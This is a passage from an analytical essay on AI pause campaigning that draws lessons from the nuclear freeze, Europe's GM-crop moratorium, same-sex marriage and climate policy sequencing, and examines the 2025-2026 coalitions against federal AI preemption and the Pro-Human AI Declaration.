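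In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Four months later, before the members elected that November took office, the same House voted 245 to 176 to withhold money for producing the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. This smaller demand won 43 more votes than the freeze had. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with the result and wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons program.

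This is unusually direct evidence against the blocking claim, because it follows the same legislators over time. But it doesn't show that the freeze campaign caused the MX vote. President Reagan had just announced a plan to pack the missiles closely together, which many members found absurd. Ranchers, taxpayers' groups and the Mormon church had already fought an earlier plan to spread them across Utah and Nevada. The freeze resolution had also lost narrowly, by 204 to 202, and a lopsided defeat might have made the movement look weak.

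In May 1983 the new House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. By then, according to Cortright, it had grown from 16 lines to 152, and it left the president to decide "when and how" to freeze. Representative Leon Panetta told his colleagues that hawks and doves could read anything they wanted into it. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected it. Twenty days after passing the resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. Since the House has 435 members, at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile.

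Those members are good evidence for Meyer's account of how politicians absorb a movement. They took up its slogan, which was easy to do, and voters who wanted a freeze could believe that Congress was acting. Democratic presidential candidates endorsed the freeze in 1984, so activists put their effort into elections, and Walter Mondale's heavy defeat left the campaign without an obvious next step. Meyer also thinks the demand was hard to turn from a slogan into policy, because citizens' groups are poorly placed to supervise the details of arms control. Politicians could absorb supporters of an AI pause in the same way by passing a nonbinding resolution, since members could vote for it and then oppose both audits and a real halt.

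Smaller measures kept advancing after the freeze stalled. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles. Cortright counts this as a cut to a quarter of the original 200, although Reagan had already halved that figure in 1981. Campaigners then concentrated on testing. In August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests, but the Senate did not agree. In 1992 both chambers passed a nine-month moratorium and a plan to end testing after 1996. President George H. W. Bush opposed the moratorium but signed it because its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included $500 million for a physics project in Texas. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since.

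Campaigners also claim to have changed Reagan's policy. He took office hostile to arms control and planning to expand the nuclear arsenal. In an April 1982 radio address, as the movement grew, he told protesters he was with them and said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He repeated that line in his 1984 State of the Union address and promised to negotiate. Cortright stresses that this happened before Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who agreed to deep cuts, came to power in 1985. Members of Congress had also made their support for the MX conditional on serious negotiations, which gave Reagan a practical reason to shift.

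The timing fits, but Reagan had other reasons to change. He seems to have sincerely disliked nuclear weapons, and a tense NATO exercise in November 1983 made him more aware of Soviet fears. He was also facing reelection, which gave him reason to sound peaceful even without a freeze campaign. It is easier to believe that the movement influenced what he said than that it influenced the treaties he signed, since negotiations remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took power.

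Some historians think the nuclear freeze campaign was not militant enough. According to the publisher Macmillan's description of one history of the movement, the lack of a militant wing made the campaign easier for politicians to co-opt and discouraged more substantial concessions. If so, the campaign lacked a radical flank effect, but there was only one freeze movement, so nobody can compare it with a more militant version.

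### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In Europe, a halt came first and stricter regulation followed. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in late 1998, in what is called a de facto moratorium because no law announced it. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up approvals until the EU had new rules on labeling GM food and tracing its ingredients. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to deny an approval the majority it needed. The European Commission could legally have approved crops when ministers deadlocked, but it was unwilling to force them on countries that opposed them.

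The halt worked as leverage because companies could not sell anything new until the law changed. National governments had also begun to impose their own bans, and companies preferred one strict European law to differing national rules. The EU tightened its approval process in 2001. In 2003 it required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was genetically modified. Approvals resumed in May 2004, with a variety of sweet corn.

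A halt already in force can make legislators accept much stricter rules, as the earlier scale for AI rules shows. Suppose a legislator friendly to industry would most like a law at 1. If the law stays at 0 when a bill fails, she will accept nothing stricter than 2. If development has already stopped and the law stays at 10 when a bill fails, she will accept any law milder than a halt, including approval before release at 7. A refused pause gives moderates none of this leverage, because the law stays at 0.

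Several things made the halt possible:

- Mad cow disease, the arrival of the first GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep all made news within a year in 1996 and 1997. None was evidence that GM food was dangerous, but together they made people suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing.
- Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.
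- Campaigners persuaded supermarkets to drop GM ingredients in 1998 and 1999. Shoppers gave up little, because GM food was barely cheaper.
- Green parties held office in several countries and could act on the protesters' demands.

In 2023 a researcher who had joined several AI protests studied the campaign against GM crops for lessons about an American AI pause. The researcher concluded that protests could make people take the danger of AI more seriously, but that a pause was unlikely in the short run, mainly because no party in power supported one. However, small GM protests had drawn wide coverage and overcome a powerful industry. The researcher thought biotech companies had probably lobbied harder than AI companies were lobbying in 2023.

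Parts of that comparison are out of date. AI campaigners now have allies such as Sanders and Casar, though not a governing party, and the Hugging Face incident gave them an alarming event that actually involved AI. The AI industry is also spending far more than biotech did. American biotech companies spent over $140 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2003, while Leading the Future and its affiliates raised about that much in roughly eight months. The sums are not strictly comparable, because one is for lobbying and the other for elections, and prices have risen, but campaigners can no longer assume that their opponent is weaker than Monsanto was.

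A more important difference is what happens when politicians do nothing. In Europe nobody could plant or sell a new GM crop without approval, so a deadlock stopped the technology. In the United States developers can train a new AI model unless a law forbids it, so a deadlock lets them continue. Five European governments could impose a halt by withholding their votes, whereas supporters of an AI pause need a majority in the House, usually 60 senators, and the president. The two cases would be more alike if Congress first required approval before training, because opponents of AI could then stop new models by blocking approvals. Pause campaigners therefore have good reason to want an approval law, and AI companies have good reason to fear one.

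Europe's halt also never stopped GM crops elsewhere. By 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, compared with roughly 0.1 million in the EU. That was acceptable to Europeans who mainly wanted to keep GM food out of their own fields and shops, but a regional halt on AI would not satisfy someone who fears that a superintelligent system built in any country could endanger every other.

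The European figure also gives legislators a reason for suspicion. The five governments had asked for a halt until better rules were in place. The EU adopted such rules, but GM crops remained rare in European fields, and in 2015 it let countries ban the cultivation of even approved crops. An opponent of AI audits could cite this as a case where a temporary pause and a strict approval process together came close to a ban.

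### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Campaigners for same-sex marriage often got a smaller reform by asking a court for the larger one. In 1999 Vermont's highest court ruled for three couples who had been refused marriage licenses, but let the legislature choose the remedy. In 2000 the legislature created civil unions, which gave same-sex couples the state-level rights of marriage. Without the demand for marriage, Vermont would probably not have passed civil unions that year.

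In November 2003 the highest court in Massachusetts went further and ordered the state to allow same-sex marriage. In 2004 voters in 13 states amended their constitutions to ban it. Nine of these amendments also ruled out civil unions or similar arrangements. In 2008 Michigan's highest court decided that the state's amendment also prevented public employers from giving health insurance to employees' same-sex partners. So some couples did lose a smaller benefit because of the demand for marriage. As with Morton Grove's handgun ban, the reaction came after a large demand had succeeded, not after a government had refused one.

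Most of these states already banned same-sex marriage by ordinary law and were not close to allowing civil unions. The amendments mattered mainly because they are harder to repeal than ordinary laws. Moderate demands also met resistance. More than a dozen Vermont legislators who had supported civil unions lost their seats in 2000, three years before the Massachusetts ruling.

Researchers disagree about the backlash partly because they measure different things. The legal historian Michael Klarman has argued that the Massachusetts ruling set off a powerful political reaction, although he thinks litigation advanced the cause in the long run. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage fell from 42% in 2004 to 37% in 2005 but reached 60% by 2015. Benjamin Bishin and three other political scientists looked for a backlash in public opinion, using survey experiments and the Supreme Court's 2013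 marriage rulings. They found none, even among groups inclined to dislike gay people.

Both findings can be right, because a court ruling can lead people who already oppose same-sex marriage to donate, organize and put an amendment on the ballot without changing anyone's mind. Polls would show no backlash, but the law would still change. Similarly, stable public support for AI audits would not rule out harm from a pause campaign, because the campaign could prompt previously inactive opponents to act.

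After the 2004 losses, advocates planned a state-by-state campaign. A 2005 strategy paper set goals of marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten, more limited protections in another ten, and more favorable public opinion in the remaining twenty. The national groups hoped that wins in enough states would lead the Supreme Court or Congress to act nationwide. In the meantime, they could campaign where they were most likely to win.

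Civil unions don't seem to have satisfied people for long. Nine states created them between 2000 and 2013, and all nine allowed same-sex marriage by the end of 2014. In six of them, including Vermont in 2009, the legislature legalized it before any court required it. Connecticut's highest court ruled in 2008 that civil unions were an inferior status, which made the smaller reform an argument for the larger one. These were mostly liberal states, which might have allowed same-sex marriage just as soon without civil unions. Still, there is little sign that civil unions blocked marriage in these states.

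In June 2015 the Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage, 15 years after Vermont's first civil unions. By then people in many states had relatives, neighbors or colleagues in same-sex marriages, and could see that their own marriages were unaffected. In 2007 opponents in Massachusetts needed only 50 of the legislature's 200 votes to advance a ban, and got 45.

### Climate policy

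Climate policy research has the most developed theory of why small steps might lead to larger ones. Economists generally consider a price on carbon the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have struggled to impose one. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, argue that leaders such as California and the European Union first supported clean technology. That support created companies with an interest in cutting emissions and made the technology cheaper, which made stricter rules politically easier.

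Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, turned this idea into a general model. Their 2017 working version, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, describes several barriers that hold policy back at once: high costs, opposition from the groups that would pay, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. The most restrictive barrier limits how strict a policy the government can pass. A good first policy relaxes that barrier, so the government can pass stricter rules until the next most restrictive barrier stops it.

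Germany is one of their two main examples. From 2000 it guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price and a connection to the grid. At the time, solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour, but costs fell steeply as manufacturers gained experience. New manufacturers and investors formed a coalition strong enough to oppose the large utilities. Germany's target for renewable electricity rose from 20% by 2020 to at least 80% by 2050. California, their other example, raised its target from 20% to 50%. Its clean energy companies helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have suspended the state's climate law. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, calls this process a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey.

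Early steps can also create the wrong supporters, such as companies that fight to keep their subsidies after the technology is mature. In Germany, the surcharge that paid for renewable power rose from €35.90 to €52.70 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013, causing a public outcry. The government kept heavy industry's support by excusing more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from some or all of the surcharge. This protected the policy but gave another group a privilege to defend.

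The evidence that early steps cause later ones is suggestive at best. Pahle and colleagues say a convincing case has to identify the barrier, show how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result, which they admit is very hard. They also chose Germany and California because both were leaders. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) studied a wider group, the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing. Their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), examined countries that eventually adopted a national carbon price and found that all of them did so late.

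The theory predicts that a carbon price will come late, but that would also happen if governments simply did the easy things first and the early policies had no effect on the later ones. Studying only countries that reached a carbon price also leaves out any that took the early steps and stopped there. The United States fits the theory poorly. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy, and much of the investment went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the tax credits, but that July most of them put party loyalty first and voted for a law that ended many of the credits early.

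### Supporters, pressure and time

| Campaign | Did the early step create supporters for the next? | Did it remove pressure? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Few, apart from officials who gained experience of arms control | Yes, because most fallout stopped | 33 years from the partial treaty to a signed comprehensive one |
| Nuclear freeze | Some, in a lobbying network that went on to fight the MX and testing | Yes, after the House resolution and Reagan's change of tone | 12 years from the demand to an American halt in testing, and no full freeze |
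| GM crops | Yes, among supermarkets and governments that had committed themselves | Not much, since most countries still resisted new crops | Under 6 years from the halt to the new labeling rules |
| Marriage | Yes, among couples, their families and people who knew them | Not for long | 15 years from civil unions to marriage nationwide |
| Climate | Yes, in new industries, though some mainly defended their subsidies | Partly, where exemptions satisfied opponents | More than a decade in Germany and California, and unfinished |

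Audits would create their own supporters. Auditing firms would want more developers to need audits, regulators would want larger staffs, and companies that had already paid for audits would want their rivals to pay too. But these groups would support stricter audits, not a pause. A solar company gains each time climate policy tightens, whereas an auditor loses its customers if development stops. The climate research is therefore more encouraging for people who want demanding regulation than for people who want audits to lead to a halt. Audits would help the second group mainly by producing evidence of danger, which could persuade voters and legislators who have no financial interest in auditing.

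Whether audits would remove pressure depends on what people are worried about. The test ban ended the harm that families had noticed but did not address the arms race. Civil unions left couples with a visible grievance, because their relationship still had a different name. AI rules on deepfakes or children's use of chatbots might work like the test ban, settling the problems voters notice most and leaving catastrophic risk to specialists. Incident reports could have the opposite effect, since each serious report would remind people of the danger. Campaigners can also write the next step into the first law. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* recommended this for German coal, linking early plant closures to a higher carbon price in the following decade. The suspension clause in the FRONTIER Act does something similar for AI.

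Many pause advocates reply that there is no time for steps. They fear that developers will build superintelligence within years rather than decades, and that nobody could undo the result. A state that banned same-sex marriage in 2004 could allow it in 2014, and countries that kept testing bombs could stop later. If the advocates are right about AI, a strategy that needs 15 years to reach a halt is little use.

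The strength of this argument depends on the yearly risk of an irreversible disaster before a halt. Suppose a campaign of small steps has a 60% chance of winning a halt after 15 years, while an immediate push has a 10% chance of winning one after 3 years. If the risk is 10% a year, the small steps give a 12% chance of reaching a halt safely and the immediate push gives 7%. If the risk is 20% a year, the immediate push is better, with a 5% chance against 2%. The two strategies are equally good at a risk of about 14% a year.

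The calculation may undervalue small steps, because audits and incident reports might lower the yearly risk before any halt. It also assumes that campaigners must choose between small steps and a halt, but SANE supported the nuclear freeze while it lobbied against the MX missile. The House rejected the freeze in August 1982 and voted against the MX that December.

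## How advocacy coalitions form and fail

SANE was a single organization, so it could decide when to push for the nuclear freeze and when to fight the MX missile. The calls for an AI pause and for AI audits come mostly from different groups, and what each group gains from its demand depends partly on what the other demands.

### Two groups choosing a demand

Suppose a pause group and an audit group must each choose one demand. Each cell below lists the pause group's payoff first and the audit group's second.

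| | Audit group asks for audits | Audit group asks for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause group asks for audits** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Pause group asks for a pause** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

Each group does best when both make the demand it prefers, but both do worse if they split than if they agree on either demand. If the audit group is certain to ask for audits, the pause group should ask for them too, because its payoff is 2 if it joins and 1 if it holds out. The same reasoning applies to the audit group if the pause group is certain to ask for a pause.

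If the groups can't talk, they may not know which joint demand to expect. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each makes its favorite demand two thirds of the time. They end up divided five times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of about 1.67, less than the 2 it would get by agreeing to the other's demand. A group can try to win by making it hard for itself to give way. Leicht expects the pause group's volunteers to see a softer demand as betrayal, which could strengthen that group's position because the audit group would know that the pause group couldn't switch. But if the audit group has also promised its donors not to switch, the two groups will end up divided.

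The payoffs change if a radical flank helps moderates. Suppose the pause group makes the audit group look reasonable, and the audit group's meetings with lawmakers keep AI on the agenda, so that each group gets a payoff of 4 when both make their own favorite demands. Each group should then make its favorite demand whatever the other does, so they don't need to coordinate.

Once making separate demands is worth more than 2 to each group, neither has a reason to join the other. But if it is worth less than 2.5, both would do better on average by flipping a coin to choose a joint demand.

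Dividing may also benefit only one group. Suppose it gives the audit group a payoff of 4 but the pause group only 1.5, because the pause group takes the blame and gets none of the laws it wants. The pause group would rather join the call for audits and get 2, which would reduce the audit group's payoff to 3. A donor who supports both groups might then pay the pause group to keep demanding a pause. An opponent who discovered the payment could reasonably tell legislators that the two groups were working together.

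Which game applies to AI depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured. The experiments on radical flanks found at most modest gains for moderate groups, and they tested the public rather than legislators. The game also leaves out the option of combining both demands in one document, which AI groups tried in 2026.

### What brings groups together

In a 2017 review of research on social movement coalitions, Van Dyke and Amos concluded that whether a coalition forms depends mainly on social ties, organizational structure, shared ideology or identity, the political environment and resources. People find it easier to trust those they have worked with before. If two groups have never worked together, a broker they both know can vouch for each to the other.

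Staggenborg's 1986 study of the American abortion rights movement found that groups formed coalitions when they faced exceptional threats or opportunities. Once these passed, disagreements over ideology and competition for money and members made cooperation harder. A coalition can also compete with its own member organizations for the staff and funds it needs to survive.

Levi and Murphy (2006) studied the coalitions behind the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle and distinguished coalitions built for one event from those meant to last. Unions and environmentalists could march together without agreeing on trade policy. To keep working together, they needed ways to make decisions, handle disagreements and commit themselves to joint work.

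Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate campaigners could disagree about a great deal because they shared the goal of slowing and reversing warming. AI campaigners, who include Hollywood writers worried about their jobs, residents fighting a data center and researchers worried about superintelligence, have no equivalent goal. Rogers suggested that such groups might find one if they met regularly.

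### Why AI ethics researchers rejected the 2023 letter

The first footnote of the March 2023 pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a statement criticizing the letter. They worked in a field often called AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

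The four researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, and wanted regulation to force companies to be transparent. They objected to the letter's talk of powerful digital minds, which they considered hype that drew attention away from companies already taking people's data, exploiting workers and concentrating power. They also associated the letter with longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and called that ideology dangerous.

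Most of the conditions for a coalition were missing. The two sides shared an opponent in the large AI companies but disagreed about what made those companies dangerous. They also competed for the attention of the same journalists and legislators. The letter's organizers had used the ethics researchers' work as support without winning them over, and nobody had brokered an agreement between them. There were also older disagreements about how to study AI. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, connects disputes among researchers on responsible AI to a divide between functionalists, who tend to study a model in isolation, and constructivists, who pay more attention to the society around it.

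The split seems to have had more to do with the reason given for a pause than with the demand itself. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not ask for a pause, yet Bender and other critics of the letter objected to it on much the same grounds. A campaign for audits that cited extinction risk might have divided the two camps just as badly.

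The division did harm, because people who agreed on transparency rules argued in public instead of asking for the rules together. It did not last for everyone. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, criticized the extinction warnings in 2023 but endorsed a joint declaration with the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI in 2026.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214. It contained a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their own AI laws. Many groups opposed the ban for different reasons. Governors, including 17 Republicans, wanted to protect their states' powers. Parents wanted rules for chatbots and social media, musicians wanted to stop companies copying their voices, and safety advocates wanted to protect bills on frontier models. These groups could all oppose the ban without agreeing on what a good AI law would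 contain.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who supported the ban, tried to divide its opponents. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws protecting those groups. Other opponents argued that the exemptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

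The final margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear he had lost. To win, opponents needed only the 47 Democrats and independents and four of the 53 Republicans. Still, the vote counts against a strong form of the claim that asking for a pause blocks other policy demands. More than two years after the pause letter, hardly any senator would go on record to stop states from regulating AI. But PauseAI played only a small part, so the vote doesn't show how senators would have reacted to a prominent pause campaign.

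Polls help explain why so few senators defended the ban. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes preemption, found that voters rejected it by about 3 to 1 in June 2025 and again that November. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), based on a later survey of almost 6,200 people for the institute, found that 62% of American voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI use in businesses and at home.

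Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment more relevant to the Republican votes opponents needed. They described a congressional candidate to each person, choosing the candidate's party and position on AI at random. In the 17 states where Donald Trump did best in 2024, a Republican who supported limits on state AI laws lost support among both parties' voters. Republicans elsewhere did not lose support for taking that position. The researchers warned that people's reports of how they would vote deserve some skepticism. The experiment also tested limits on state laws without offering federal standards in return, so it is weak evidence of how voters would judge such a trade.

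Later in 2025, Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption, this time by attaching it to the annual defense bill, but failed. The opponents had formed what political scientists call a blocking coalition, an alliance that agrees only on stopping a measure. An enacting coalition has to agree on the text of the measure it wants to pass, which is much harder.

Imagine a safety group, a union and a conservative family group, each of which values having no new law at 0. A ban on state laws is worth −2 to each, for different reasons, so they can oppose it together without discussing anything else. Now suppose they try to write a federal law:

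- Audits are worth +2 to the safety group and 0 to the others.
- Stronger bargaining rights are worth +3 to the union, −3 to the family group and 0 to the safety group.
- Chatbot rules for children are worth +2 to the family group and 0 to the others.

A law with all three parts is worth −1 to the family group, so that group will oppose it. If the groups drop the bargaining rights, the union has no reason to campaign for the law. Without a further concession to one of the groups, no version of the law gives all three a reason to work together.

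The legislative process makes the difference larger. A federal bill usually has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers and then win the president's signature, and its opponents can stop it at any of these five stages. If the bill has an 80% chance at each stage, its overall chance is only 33%. This advantage for opponents helped AI safety groups defeat the ban on state laws, but it works against them when they ask for federal audits, and even more when they ask for a pause.

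Blackburn's later federal AI proposal shows how quickly members of a blocking coalition can separate. In 2025 she had argued that Congress should pass federal protections before overriding state laws. Her proposal, whose long title promised to eliminate "regulatory interstate chaos", was consistent with that position, but some of her allies in July 2025 had opposed preemption itself. Unions later objected to preemption in the 2026 bills as well.

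### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute acted as the broker that the two sides had lacked in 2023, and tried to get these opponents to agree on what they wanted. In January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a secret meeting in a New Orleans hotel. Nobody knew who else had been invited until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an account carried by the Institute for Family Studies. The guests included union representatives, church leaders, conservative academics and progressives who had tried to draft Sanders to run for president.

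*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, lists 33 principles. One calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Others call for independent oversight, safety tests for chatbots, protection of children, and liability for developers. The declaration doesn't call for a general pause like the one in the 2023 letter, and it doesn't mention preemption.

PauseAI, ControlAI and Fathom all signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which included something for each of them. But signing committed them to very little, because signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles. They can still split over a particular bill in Congress.

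In the earlier example, a legislator turned against an audit group only if she thought there was at least a 48% chance that it and PauseAI were one operation. Seeing Fathom and PauseAI on the same declaration shouldn't make her think this is that likely, since the declaration had 313 organizational signatories by late 2026, including a Christian school and the Arizona Green Party. But an opponent could still quote the declaration's ban on superintelligence to her and ask why Fathom had endorsed it.

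On 15 September 2026 the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR. The speakers broadly agreed that people should keep control of AI and that the country needed stronger safeguards, but they did not agree on a bill.

| Participant | Main concern | Policies they supported |
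|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | AI escaping human control, and a few companies deciding its future | A pause until a new federal regulator had set rules, a ban on superintelligence, and a treaty with China |
| Greg Casar | Systems too powerful for people to control | A ban on such systems, with American rules as a first step towards a treaty |
| Steve Bannon | The power of technology companies, and China | Cutting China off from American AI technology, then regulation at home |
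| AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation | Jobs and working conditions | Stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop and use AI |

The deepest disagreement was about China. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to negotiate a pause. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. He also wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Some policies could satisfy both men. Casar said that export controls could help limit dangerous AI abroad (Common Dreams, 2026). But a global pause would require the two governments to check each other's compliance, which would be hard to combine with Bannon's quarantine.

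Speakers also gave different reasons for acting. The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reports that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, talked about unemployment and the dignity of work. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) lists Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, among the speakers. The program therefore included both her audit bill and Casar's proposed ban, eight days before Sanders and Casar unveiled their legislation. Trahan evidently didn't think sharing a platform with pause supporters would ruin her bill's chances, though she was already a committed supporter of audits.

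The declaration does not mention preemption, but the alliance against it was more solid on the right than that omission suggests. The day before the Assembly, Bannon said on his podcast that Congress should not stop states from enforcing their own AI rules (Rozen, 2026, *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions*). A federal audit bill that overrode state laws could therefore lose his support even if he liked the audits.

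Critics of pause campaigns could cite House Speaker Mike Johnson's comments that weekend. While lawmakers were urging him to pass AI safeguards, he said Congress couldn't impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, and he gave the same reason for not rushing to regulate AI at all. He seems to have treated safeguards and a pause as one idea. But he also wanted companies, rather than Congress, to police safety, so he might have used the China argument against audits even if nobody had asked for a pause.

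*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause the day after the Assembly. The presence of conservatives may have made this seem safer. The heads of several AI companies had also just called for slowing development, which gave her another reason to act that week.

### Do safety advocates lose control?

Leicht predicted that a popular movement would be "captured" and push misguided proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, feared that allies who understood AI poorly would overwhelm safety advocates. The 2026 alliance is an early test of these predictions.

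The Future of Life Institute kept considerable control over the declaration. It chose whom to invite, and its name is the only one under the preamble. The declaration's principle on superintelligence repeats the conditions in the institute's 2025 statement. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, reports that the members wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. That account comes from the organizer, but the declaration's contents support the view that safety advocates did not lose the subject they cared about most. The first seven of the 33 principles are about keeping people in control of AI.

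Catastrophic risk also remained a topic at the Assembly, where Sanders, the most prominent populist there, talked about AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping control. Leicht had expected politicians to take up the issue of jobs and drop catastrophic risk. Bannon fits that prediction better, since he told the audience "We're not doomers" and proposed policies on China that could prevent the treaty many safety advocates want.

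However, it is easier to keep control of a declaration than of a law, because members can sign a vague sentence for different reasons. When the institute published its superintelligence statement in 2025, newspapers described it as a call for a ban, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes him explaining that it simply required adequate safety measures. Legislators drafting a bill would have to choose between these readings, which would disappoint some signatories.

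The unions kept their own priorities from the start. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached a statement to the declaration, supporting the "spirit" of its principles and adding eight demands, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and job training. At a press conference with Sanders in April, union leaders called for workers to have more say in how companies introduce AI, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). This demand concerns how AI spreads, not whether its development continues. Data centers could also divide the unions from Sanders. He wanted to stop their construction, but Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) quoted a speaker at a union convention in June who argued that "we can build data centers responsibly".

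Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing allies for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks safety advocates have more to lose by staying out of coalitions than by joining them. He told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress will act on AI in any case and that organized groups will shape the result. If he is right, safety advocates who refuse to work with unions and churches would have no influence over a law those groups help to write.

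The alliance could also change its founders' priorities without anyone taking control of it. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a campaign aimed at people already feeling AI's effects, with a budget of up to $8 million for advertisements in five states. In 2023 the institute had asked laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models, and by 2026 it was also campaigning about children, families and work. The broader campaign may win allies for its older demands, or its new supporters may be satisfied with rules on chatbots. Catastrophic risk has so far remained in the alliance's joint demands, contrary to the prediction that it would disappear, but the alliance hasn't yet had to decide what to give up to get a law passed.

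### Shared funders

A shared funder can help groups cooperate. The Future of Life Institute could organize meetings that a small volunteer group could not afford, and a donor who supports several groups can discourage them from fighting over the same supporters. But if the donor's budget is fixed, the groups still compete for grants. A group may also keep quiet about a disagreement because it fears losing its grant, which makes the coalition look more united than it is.

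The institute has also donated to the publisher of Transformer, a publication that covers it, as Transformer disclosed in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. An opponent looking for signs of a coordinated operation could point to the donation, though it doesn't make the reporting wrong.

Unions and churches make that accusation less convincing because they have their own members and money, which also means safety donors have little power over them. The AFL-CIO can leave an alliance that ignores workers without risking its budget, whereas a small safety group that depends on the same donors as its partners may have to stay. Adding independent allies therefore makes a coalition more credible but harder to hold together.

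A permanent organization, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has since formed alongside the declaration. It has more than 50 member organizations, a chief executive and an executive director. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, founder of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. It plans to coordinate state, federal and international policy. It gives the alliance some of the organizational structure that Levi and Murphy thought lasting coalitions needed, but it is also another organization that has to raise money, which is the source of tension Staggenborg described.

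### Violence by outsiders

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

A group can forbid its members to break the law, as PauseAI does, but it can't choose who reads its warnings or joins a public chat. If one of those people is suspected of an attack, the group's allies have to decide whether to stand by it. They may believe the group wasn't involved but worry that legislators will think it was. The danger is similar when the suspect belongs to another group. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a Stop AI activist,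 and PauseAI also issued a statement condemning violence.

A legislator learns little from such a statement, because almost every group would make one whether or not it had encouraged the attacker. She learns more when a group gives something up. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

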